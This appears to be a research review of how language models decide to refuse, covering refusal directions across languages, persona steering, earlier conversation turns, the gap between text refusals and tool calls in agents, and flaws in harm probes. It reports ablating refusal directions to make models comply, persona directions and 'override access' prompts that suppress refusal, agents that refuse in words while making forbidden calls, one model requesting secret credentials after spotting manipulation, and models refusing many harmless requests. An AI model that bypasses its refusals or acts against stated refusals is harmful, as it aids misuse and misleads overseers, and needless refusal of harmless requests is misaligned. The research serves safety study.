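Both studies count a reply as an answer if a classifier does not label it a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues first automatically checked each reply's language, characters and length, and excluded the few that failed. But native speakers who read replies in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found repeated text, switches into other languages and corrupted script. Some of the replies counted as answers may therefore be unusable.

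A fairer comparison also counts refusals of harmless requests, as Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) did for three models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 78.9 percent in medium-resource ones. In low-resource languages, they refused 43.9 percent of harmful requests and 9.8 percent of harmless ones. The two low-resource rates give a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.1. If only the refusal threshold differed between languages, *d′* would be the same in high-resource languages, and the models would refuse about half of the harmless requests there. They refused far fewer, so in low-resource languages their refusals also distinguish harmful from harmless requests less well.

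### Does a refusal direction from one language work in another?

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models processed requests in other languages. The models then answered most harmful requests, even in languages where they normally refuse. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90 percent in every language where the model had been refusing reliably. When the researchers added the English direction instead, Gemma-2-9B answered no harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance rate in Yoruba fell from 58 to 28 percent.

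The refusal directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B their similarity peaked about a third of the way through the network, which is hard to explain by the shared vocabulary of refusing. But Wang and colleagues left out harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, then chose the direction whose removal most reduced the probability that a response opened with a refusal. They were therefore looking for whatever produces refusals, and separate detectors in each language could all feed into it. The result fits the shared-output account as well as it fits the unified one.

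The paper suggests that the model separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in Yoruba, but the paper's own measure gives this only mixed support. In Llama-3.1-8B, the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight and distinct clusters, was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. German scored lower than Yoruba, yet Llama refuses nearly all harmful requests in German and very few in Yoruba.

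Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered in each language, before and after Ivanova removed a refusal direction.

| Source of the direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
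|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions transfer well, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English. Since compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already high, Ivanova divides each increase by the largest increase possible:

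Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail in every language tested. This conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, which has a Δ of 0.30 in English and 0.63 in Belarusian.

The way researchers compute these directions probably explains much of the asymmetry. Qwen refuses nearly all harmful requests in English, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts includes whatever produces a refusal. In Bashkir and Tajik it refuses only about one in ten, so the difference mostly reflects what the prompts are about. A weak Bashkir direction is therefore poor evidence that refusal works by a separate mechanism in Bashkir. In fact, adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The proportional drop was much larger in Belarusian, from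 25 to 1 percent.

Studies of the harm signal itself seem to disagree. Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, **r**ₑ, and in another language, **r**ₗ. They then measured how much of the English difference was also present in the other language:

Retained component = (**r**ₑ · **r**ₗ) / (**r**ₑ · **r**ₑ).

It was below 10 percent for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. Aziz and colleagues instead scored prompts along a harm direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, including Swahili and Amharic, these scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than chance, usually with an AUROC above 0.85.

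AUROC can be high even when the retained component is small. Suppose the average harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart along the harm direction in English but only 1 unit apart in Swahili, so the retained component is 10 percent. If scores within each Swahili group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two groups still overlap little and the AUROC is 0.92.

That cannot explain the negative values that Oppong and colleagues found, such as −7.4 percent for Amharic in Llama. With a negative value, harmless prompts would tend to rank above harmful ones. The choice of prompts may account for some of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so their direction may partly detect differences in topic or style. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that models split Amharic into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements.

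### How can models share a harm signal but refuse unequally?

The closest match between languages comes from Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested it on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the harm directions had an average cosine of 0.95 between two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The activations there also carried less information about which language was used. A probe identified the language with 99.6 percent accuracy near the input, 40 percent in the middle and 96 percent at the end. Guessing would give 17 percent.

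Ifebi and colleagues found much less agreement between languages in their three models. The English harm subspace was 40 to 65 degrees from those of the other tier 1 languages and almost perpendicular to those of the tier 4 languages. But they compared the weights of separately trained probes, while Kompella and Mahajan compared differences between means. Probe weights also depend on how activations vary within each group, so two probes with quite different weights can classify prompts in much the same way. The larger angles therefore do not show that the underlying harm signals differ by as much.

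A model can share a harm direction across languages and still refuse at different rates. Kompella and Mahajan describe a refusal gap between English and Indian languages in Sarvam-30B. They also measured one in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 7 percent of harmful requests in English and an average of 28 percent in Indian languages.

One reason is that cosine similarity ignores length. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If the model refused any request that scored more than 30 above the average harmless one, it would refuse the average harmful request in English but answer the same request in Hindi. For harmful requests, weakening the signal has the same effect as raising the threshold. Aziz and colleagues observed a similar drop in harm scores in low-resource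 languages, where they also had to add more of the harm direction before refusals peaked.

The processing between the harm signal and the refusal can also differ between languages. In Sarvam-30B, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. This change grew towards the output. Kompella and Mahajan also listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm in each language. English shared five to seven of them with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two by the last layer. These experts were identified by correlation, so the overlap does not show that different experts cause the gap.

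An intervention gives better evidence that the shared signal affects refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction throughout generation, Sarvam-30B refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages. A random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13 percent of them. The harm direction also made the model refuse 4 percent of harmless requests.

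### What happens when the model takes on a persona?

A persona is an identity or character that a prompt asks a model to adopt. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that refusal rates varied between personas, even ones with similar meanings. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models demographic personas for harmless tasks such as judging whether a text is polite. The models refused 14.68 percent of the time on average, much more often than without a persona. When the persona was described as black, some models never refused and others refused up to 40 percent of the time. Different refusal rates for near-synonyms look more like reactions to particular words than changes in a model's threshold for refusing, though a persona could also change that threshold.

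*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies how a persona inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B affects refusal. Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive. They then added this direction late in the network while each model responded to 313 harmful requests.

| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
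|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed slightly later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then a random direction removed slightly later | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Added, with the refusal direction strengthened early | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Added, with the refusal direction strengthened late | 65.5% | 70.0% |

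Removing the persona direction slightly later than the layer where it was added largely restored refusals, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The suppression of refusal therefore still depended on the persona component at that later point. This is a better test than removing the direction at the same layer, which just undoes the intervention, because the layers in between have already processed the change.

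Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of a refusal that the model has already computed. This conclusion partly follows from the experiment's design, because a direction added in late layers cannot affect earlier ones. Strengthening the direction in early layers left few refusals, but that result isn't conclusive either. A judge model also found almost no harmful information in the replies, so the strengthening may have disrupted them in some other way.

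The persona direction is also closer to an instruction to answer than to an ordinary character. Some of the evasive instructions used to derive it explicitly told the model to refuse, and it points slightly away from the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Adding it did not make Llama reliably answer harmful requests: 56 percent of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Both models still answered 50 harmless questions coherently, so the intervention did not damage their replies in general. But no control added a random direction of the same size, which would show how much of the effect on harmful requests any large disturbance could produce.

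Models may also depend less on a persona direction unless it is strengthened. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a persona direction from OLMo-3 changed 1 of 100 decisions, and removing random directions changed none.

### Do earlier turns change later refusals?

An earlier exchange can change how a model responds to the same request. Jordan tested this on nine production models with 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of real institution. Each model received each question ten times with no earlier turn and ten times after a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution.

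The harmless first turn lowered later compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, with an average of 17.8. Seven of the nine drops were statistically significant. The share of questions answered fell from 29.3 to 10.8 percent for Claude Opus 5, from 58.8 to 41.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24.7 to 0.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A refusal earlier in the conversation raised later compliance in some model families and lowered it in others.

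Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it fully answered the question, so partial answers and requests for clarification also contributed to the drop. The factual first question may have led the models to treat the next question as calling for evidence rather than opinion. Jordan did not test a harmless first turn on an unrelated topic, which would help show whether any earlier exchange has the same effect.

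The questions were also borderline, because Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. A small shift in the refusal threshold could therefore change whether many of them were refused. The questions were not requests for dangerous help. An earlier exchange can have the opposite effect on such requests, and Jordan cites work in which gradual escalation made models more likely to comply with them.

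### Which results show a different judgement of harm?

A low refusal rate can have different causes in different languages. When Aziz and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili, it refused 38.6 percent of harmful requests and 0.8 percent of harmless ones. These rates give a sensitivity *d′* of 2.1 and a criterion *c* of 1.3, so the model distinguishes the two kinds of request fairly well but is biased towards answering. In Amharic, it refused 9.8 percent of harmful requests and 7.0 percent of harmless ones. The criterion is almost the same, at 1.4, but *d′* is only 0.2, so whether the model refuses barely depends on whether the request is harmful.

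Aziz and colleagues could still read a harm signal from Llama's activations in Amharic, so the model may recognise harm in that language, but the signal may have little influence on whether it refuses. To investigate, they trained a classifier on the models' activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the harm direction to the model's activations; otherwise, they removed it. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from 60 to 80 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, from 15 to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 27 to 42 in Llama.

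Gemma and Qwen still failed to refuse some harmful requests, mostly for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier missed 94 percent of these requests. In Qwen, it flagged 68 percent of them, but adding the harm direction did not make the model refuse. A better threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's.

The best evidence that models judge harm differently in some languages comes from Yoruba and Zulu in the Minionese benchmark. Probes trained separately for each language reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in tiers 1 to 3, but fell close to chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Each harmful request had a harmless twin of similar structure, so the probes could not rely on obvious differences in length or form. In tier 3, the probes still worked but refusals often failed, so the harm signal was present but too weak or too poorly connected to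 trigger a refusal. The shorter harm differences in Sarvam-30B point to the same explanation.

The persona experiment is also consistent with a change of threshold, because refusals returned once Zhong and Li removed the persona direction or strengthened the refusal direction late in the network. They would need to apply a harm probe with and without the persona to confirm that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. The drop in compliance after a harmless turn also looks like a change of threshold. But Jordan's 60 questions were all of one borderline kind, so we can't tell from the refusal rates whether the models separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before.

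## Does refusal in conversation carry over to tool use?

Unlike rewording or translating a request, giving a model tools changes what it can do as well as what it reads. Its output can be a structured call that software carries out, such as a database query or a bank transfer. A model set up to act this way is called an *agent*. Several studies from 2026 measured how often models that refuse requests in chat still act on them when they have tools, and some looked for the cause inside the models.

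### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark to detect models that refuse in text and act anyway. In February 2026 they tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each model worked as an assistant in six regulated fields, including law, finance and pharmaceuticals, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. The system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The benchmark covers 17,420 runs and defines five measures, three of which matter here:

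- *TC-safe*: the model attempts no forbidden tool call.
- *T-safe*: its final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data.
- *GAP*: the run is T-safe but not TC-safe.

GAP cases made up less than 10 percent of harmful runs for every model except GPT-5.2, which reached 21 percent under the neutral prompt and 28 percent under the tool-encouraging prompt. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 percent), compared with 7 percent for Claude. Under the safety prompt, 219 GAP cases remained across the six models, about 5 percent of harmful runs.

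In some of these cases, the model may have started to comply and then refused. The benchmark scores the final reply, which follows the tool calls, so a model that fetched private data and then declined to pass it on counts as a GAP case. The share of TC-safe runs is also hard to interpret, because a run with no tool calls counts as TC-safe. Under the neutral prompt, Claude was TC-safe in 80 percent of runs and the other models in 21 to 33 percent, but Claude called no tools in 74 percent of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was TC-safe in only 11 to 24 percent.

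Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that partly separate processes produce text and tool calls, and that safety training has mainly affected the text. Their data do not support a complete separation, because the safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models. GPT-5.2's TC-safe rate rose from 31 to 73 percent.

### The same request in chat and with tools

GAP compares words and actions within a single run, so it does not show what the model would have done in plain chat. Gupta and colleagues compared plain chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request appeared in three versions: plain chat, tools with ordinary prompting, and tools with added pressure, such as a claim to have override access. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected records or left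 out a required approval.

Their main measure, *conditioned divergence*, covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

Conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

This keeps a model's overall refusal rate in chat from directly raising or lowering the result. The table shows the result for both tool versions. The last column, calculated from the published totals, gives the rate of unsafe calls for harmful requests that the model had *not* refused in chat.

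| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary | Divergence, pressure | Unsafe calls if not refused in chat, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe tool calls less often for requests it had refused in chat, so the chat decision carries over to some extent. But in Qwen and Command-R, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Pressure raised divergence in only two models. A system prompt that stressed safety cut divergence from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen.

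A model can avoid making an unsafe tool call without refusing the request. Command-R called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral-7B fetched a supplied web page for only 8 percent of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer without fetching the page for 60 percent of them.

The recorded calls can also be ambiguous. In one run, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file but offered to demonstrate the tool call without executing it. The software still logged a real call, which may have been meant as an illustration.

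The gap between refusal in chat and in tool use depends heavily on the test. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time. Once the models had a transfer tool, they broke or tried to break the rule in up to 85 percent of scenarios of one type. In chat, Llama never recommended breaking it, while Mistral did so in up to 18 percent of scenarios. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a smaller gap in models that process images as well as text. Tool use raised their failures to refuse by only 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

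### Five steps from chat to tool use

Gupta and colleagues worded their tool prompts differently from their chat prompts, so they could not isolate the effect of having tools. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request itself unchanged. They took harmful requests from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simple stand-in tools, and gave them to eight open models under five conditions:

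1. **Chat:** a plain system prompt, no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose.
2. **Agent prompt:** a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant and urges it to act through tools, but no actual tools.
3. **Tools visible, milder prompt:** the tools for the task and seven generic ones, with an instruction to answer in prose. The system prompt no longer urges the model to make calls.
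4. **Tools visible, full prompt:** the same tools and instruction, with the full agent prompt.
5. **Tool use:** the same tools and full prompt, with an instruction to carry out the request by calling them.

They wrote the instructions in three different ways and sampled eight replies to each version. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible, milder | Tools visible, full | Tool use |
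|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

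Refusal fell from chat to tool use in all eight models, by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 (Llama-3.1-8B). The agent prompt had no consistent effect by itself. Adding visible tools lowered refusal in every model, even though the instruction still asked for prose. This step accounts for 35 to 88 percent of the total fall with the full prompt and 23 to 62 percent with the milder prompt.

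The team repeated the comparison between chat and tool use in 250 scenarios where the model should not disclose someone's private information. Refusal fell from 99.6 to 0.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the drop in gpt-oss-20b, from 34.0 to 29.6 percent, was not statistically significant.

The refusal rates in chat and with tools are not fully comparable because they were measured differently. In chat, another language model judged whether a reply was a refusal. With tools, software checked whether the model called one of the functions needed for the harmful task. A model that made no such call for some other reason could count as refusing, which would make the gap between the two rates look smaller than it is.

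Missing tools may also explain some of the high refusal rate in chat, which would make the gap look larger. AgentHarm requests ask for actions, and a chat model without tools cannot perform them. The team did not count replies that mentioned only a lack of access as refusals, but many Llama refusals gave no reason. By the same measure, the eight models also refused 23 to 61 percent of the *harmless* requests in chat.

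### Do models still register the harm?

The harm directions transferred between settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction computed in chat had an AUROC of 0.95 in chat and 0.81 with tools. The direction computed with tools had an AUROC of 0.89 with tools and 0.92 in chat. Yet the cosine between the two directions was only 0.22. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because two estimates from separate halves of the requests in the same setting had a cosine of 0.99.

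Rodríguez and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the units within a layer whose outputs add to the activation. An activation's *harm reading* is its position along a harm direction. For each neuron in four late layers, they calculated how much more it contributed to the harm reading on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, these differences correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 between two halves of the requests in the same setting, but only at 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tool use.

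To test whether this difference mattered, they disabled the neurons that contributed most distinctively in each setting. In all seven models, disabling 800 or more of a setting's own neurons lowered its final harm reading more than disabling the other setting's neurons. It also had a larger effect than disabling random neurons of similar overall importance. The pattern did not hold consistently for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It also did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

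These ablations show that partly different neurons support the late harm reading, but the team measured that reading, not refusal. Late layers also prepare the output, and a refusal in prose begins differently from a tool call. Suppose the two harm directions share one component, and each also has an output component specific to its setting and twice as long. If all three components are perpendicular, the directions have a cosine of only 0.2, about the value in Llama-3.1-8B, by the same arithmetic that earlier gave two unrelated triggers a cosine of 0.8. The two settings could therefore share a harm signal despite the low cosines. In most of the models, similarity between the two harm directions does fall with depth, as this explanation predicts, but the estimates from early layers are too noisy to show where the difference starts.

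### A higher threshold with tools

Rodríguez and colleagues placed the chat and tool versions of each request along a common harm direction to compare decisions at the same harm reading. In all eight models, the threshold at which the model refused half of the requests was higher with tools than in chat. In five models, the chat threshold was below the reading of every harmful request in the test, so these models refused nearly all the harmful requests in chat. With tools, refusals rose steeply past a certain reading.

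Suppose five harmful requests have chat readings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the model refuses anything at 2 or above, so it refuses all five. With tools, each reading drops by 1, to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold rises to 5, so the model refuses only the last two. The lower readings alone would not have changed any refusals, because all five still reach the old threshold of 2. The ranking of the requests stays the same, and the model refuses the two most harmful ones in both settings.

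The actual gap between refusal rates in chat and with tools was also largest among milder requests. It was 43 to 98 percentage points in the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, and smaller in the third with the highest. Refusals with tools were easier to disrupt than refusals in chat.

Equal readings on a common scale may not mean the same thing in both settings, because the harm directions differ. Tools generally shifted activations towards lower harm readings, but this shift was no larger than the shift along typical random directions, so it may reflect a general change in the model's state.

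### Does the harm signal also weaken?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, put more weight on the explanation that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less well as an agent. They wrote a similar harmless version of each of 400 harmful requests and tested both versions in chat and in an agent setting. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 percent of the harmful requests in chat but only 3 percent as an agent. A direction computed in chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat and 0.740 in the agent setting. A direction computed in the agent setting reached only 0.834 there.

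Most of the drop in the chat direction's AUROC came from the format of the tool descriptions. Developers usually write these as a *schema*, a structured list of each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When Pan and colleagues converted the schemas to plain text with the same information, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.885. Keeping the schema format but replacing its words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Longer prompts without tools had little effect. Results were broadly similar for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

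The format of tool descriptions also affected refusals. Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it. The models refused an average of 70.6 percent of harmful AgentHarm requests when the judging step used plain-text tool descriptions, and 45.0 percent when it used schemas. Neither the format of a tool description nor the grammatical mood of a request affects how harmful the request is, but both change whether a model refuses.

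Pan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict less with Rodríguez and colleagues' than the two explanations suggest, because both teams found weaker separation with tools. If harm readings are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With directions computed within each setting, *d′* fell from about 2.3 without tools to 1.75 with them in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, and from 2.1 to 1.4 in Pan and colleagues'.

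If the threshold had stayed fixed relative to the harmless requests, the weaker separation would have lowered refusal from 94 to about 85 percent in the first experiment and from 58 to about 31 percent in the second. Refusal actually fell to 10 and 3 percent. On this rough calculation, the weaker separation explains a small part of the fall in the first experiment and about half in the second. The rest must come from a higher threshold or from something that the harm direction does not capture.

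Gupta and colleagues tested the weaker-signal explanation by measuring activations along what they call a refusal direction. This report calls it a harm direction because they computed it from harmful and harmless chat requests. The signal along this direction was weaker with tools than in chat for every model except Llama. They then restored the signal to its chat value at one late layer and counted how many unsafe tool calls this eliminated.

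| Model | Unsafe calls reversed | By making a safe call | By making no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

The intervention eliminated only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models, as we would expect if the threshold were higher. In the numerical example, restoring the readings to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 while leaving the threshold at 5 would reverse only one of the three failures. Gemma was the exception, but it had made unsafe calls on only 13 percent of the prompts before the intervention. Of the tool calls that the models still made afterward, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

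This evidence for a threshold is weaker than it seems, because removing the same direction in chat made Qwen and Gemma refuse *more*, so the direction does not reliably control refusal in those models. Refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or token positions that Gupta and colleagues left unchanged.

### What the tool results mean for the three accounts

A single harm signal with a fixed threshold cannot explain these results. A single signal whose threshold differs between conversation and tool use fits better, because harm directions transfer between the two settings and the gap is largest for milder requests. The shared-output account predicts that the settings become more alike in late layers, but their harm directions mostly diverge there. If the settings share a final stage, it does not seem to handle refusals in prose and decisions about tool calls in the same way.

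Refusal could still be a set of heuristics. Rodríguez and colleagues used the same wording for each request in both settings, so a probe that only recognised telltale words would transfer too. Schema format also seems to act as a cue tied to a particular context. The evidence supports the view that the two settings share information about harm, but how that information leads to refusal depends on the setting.

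None of these experiments shows where in training the difference arose. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with acting. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested, in a limited way, whether training on text refusals also affects tool calls. It trained seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, with no tool calls in either set. On new harmful requests, tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while all three still called the tool for at least 95 percent of harmless requests. Learning to refuse in text can therefore change decisions about tools. However, the other four models lost some or all of their ordinary tool use or produced malformed calls, and the experiment used only one training run per model.

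Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so models that reason before acting may behave differently. In one GAP run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided to follow proper security practices. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would block anything the user was not allowed to see.

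## What do probes for harmful requests detect?

Much of the evidence that models recognise harm across wordings, languages and settings comes from probes. That evidence counts only if the probes respond to harm rather than to some other difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into an extreme case of this problem while preparing *Latent Safety Probes*, an audit of such probes in four open models. A fault in their software loaded placeholder strings instead of real prompts, so a probe could reach a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders. In another part of the audit, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels.

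Ordinary datasets have less obvious giveaways. Researchers often take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the two differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing as well as in harm. A probe can then be almost perfect on new prompts from the same two collections without detecting harm at all. Four changes make the test stronger:

- Testing on collections that played no part in training shows whether the probe learned the habits of one collection.
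- Giving harmful and harmless prompts nearly the same wording removes most words as a cue.
- Training a second classifier on word counts shows how much the prompt's text gives away without the model.
- Comparing the probe's scores with the model's replies shows whether it predicts behaviour or only classifies requests.

### When phrasing gives the answer away

The best-known case against harm probes is *False Sense of Security* (2025). Wang, Wei and colleagues, who are not the group that tested refusal directions across languages, trained probes on the last layer of seven models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets. The team then tested them on three new sets, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench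 and AdvBench). The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged as harmful for three of the models, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, same sets | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
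| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.2 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, although about half of the falls on Dolly were only 4 to 10 points. The probes missed harmful requests, and false alarms on Dolly rose. A threshold that was too high for the new prompts could explain the missed requests, but it would have reduced false alarms. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts.

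The probes may have learned to distinguish questions from commands. BeaverTails contains questions such as "How can I make some counterfeit money?", while a typical Alpaca prompt is a command, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". AdvBench also uses commands, including a request for instructions on stealing from a store. A probe that treats questions as harmful and commands as harmless would miss that request. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their other experiments also suggest that the probes respond to phrasing.

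In one of these, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, on the same pairs of datasets. Its accuracy was 84 to 100 percent, and usually above 95. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to sort these datasets, and it could explain the probes' high accuracy, though this result does not show that the probes relied on it. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94 to 98 percent accurate.

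In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues kept the phrasing of each request but had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these cleaned prompts. Most of the false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of AdvBench prompts flagged fell from 79 percent after cleaning to 4 percent after rephrasing. Wang and colleagues call this phrasing cue an instructional pattern. They also found that the probes respond to trigger words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words like "kill" in harmless senses.

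These results describe probes trained on data in which no harmless prompt was phrased like the harmful ones, so relying on phrasing did not increase their training error. The activations could still contain a harm signal that a better-trained probe would find. When the team asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. But these were the original datasets, in which vocabulary can largely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the team did not report the same test on the cleaned prompts.

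### Harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same words

A probe cannot rely on phrasing to detect harmful requests if harmless requests are phrased the same way. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote about 520,000 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share as many words as possible. One harmful request reads "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". The harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". As Claude wrote the pairs, software tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, so that later pairs could use them in the other kind.

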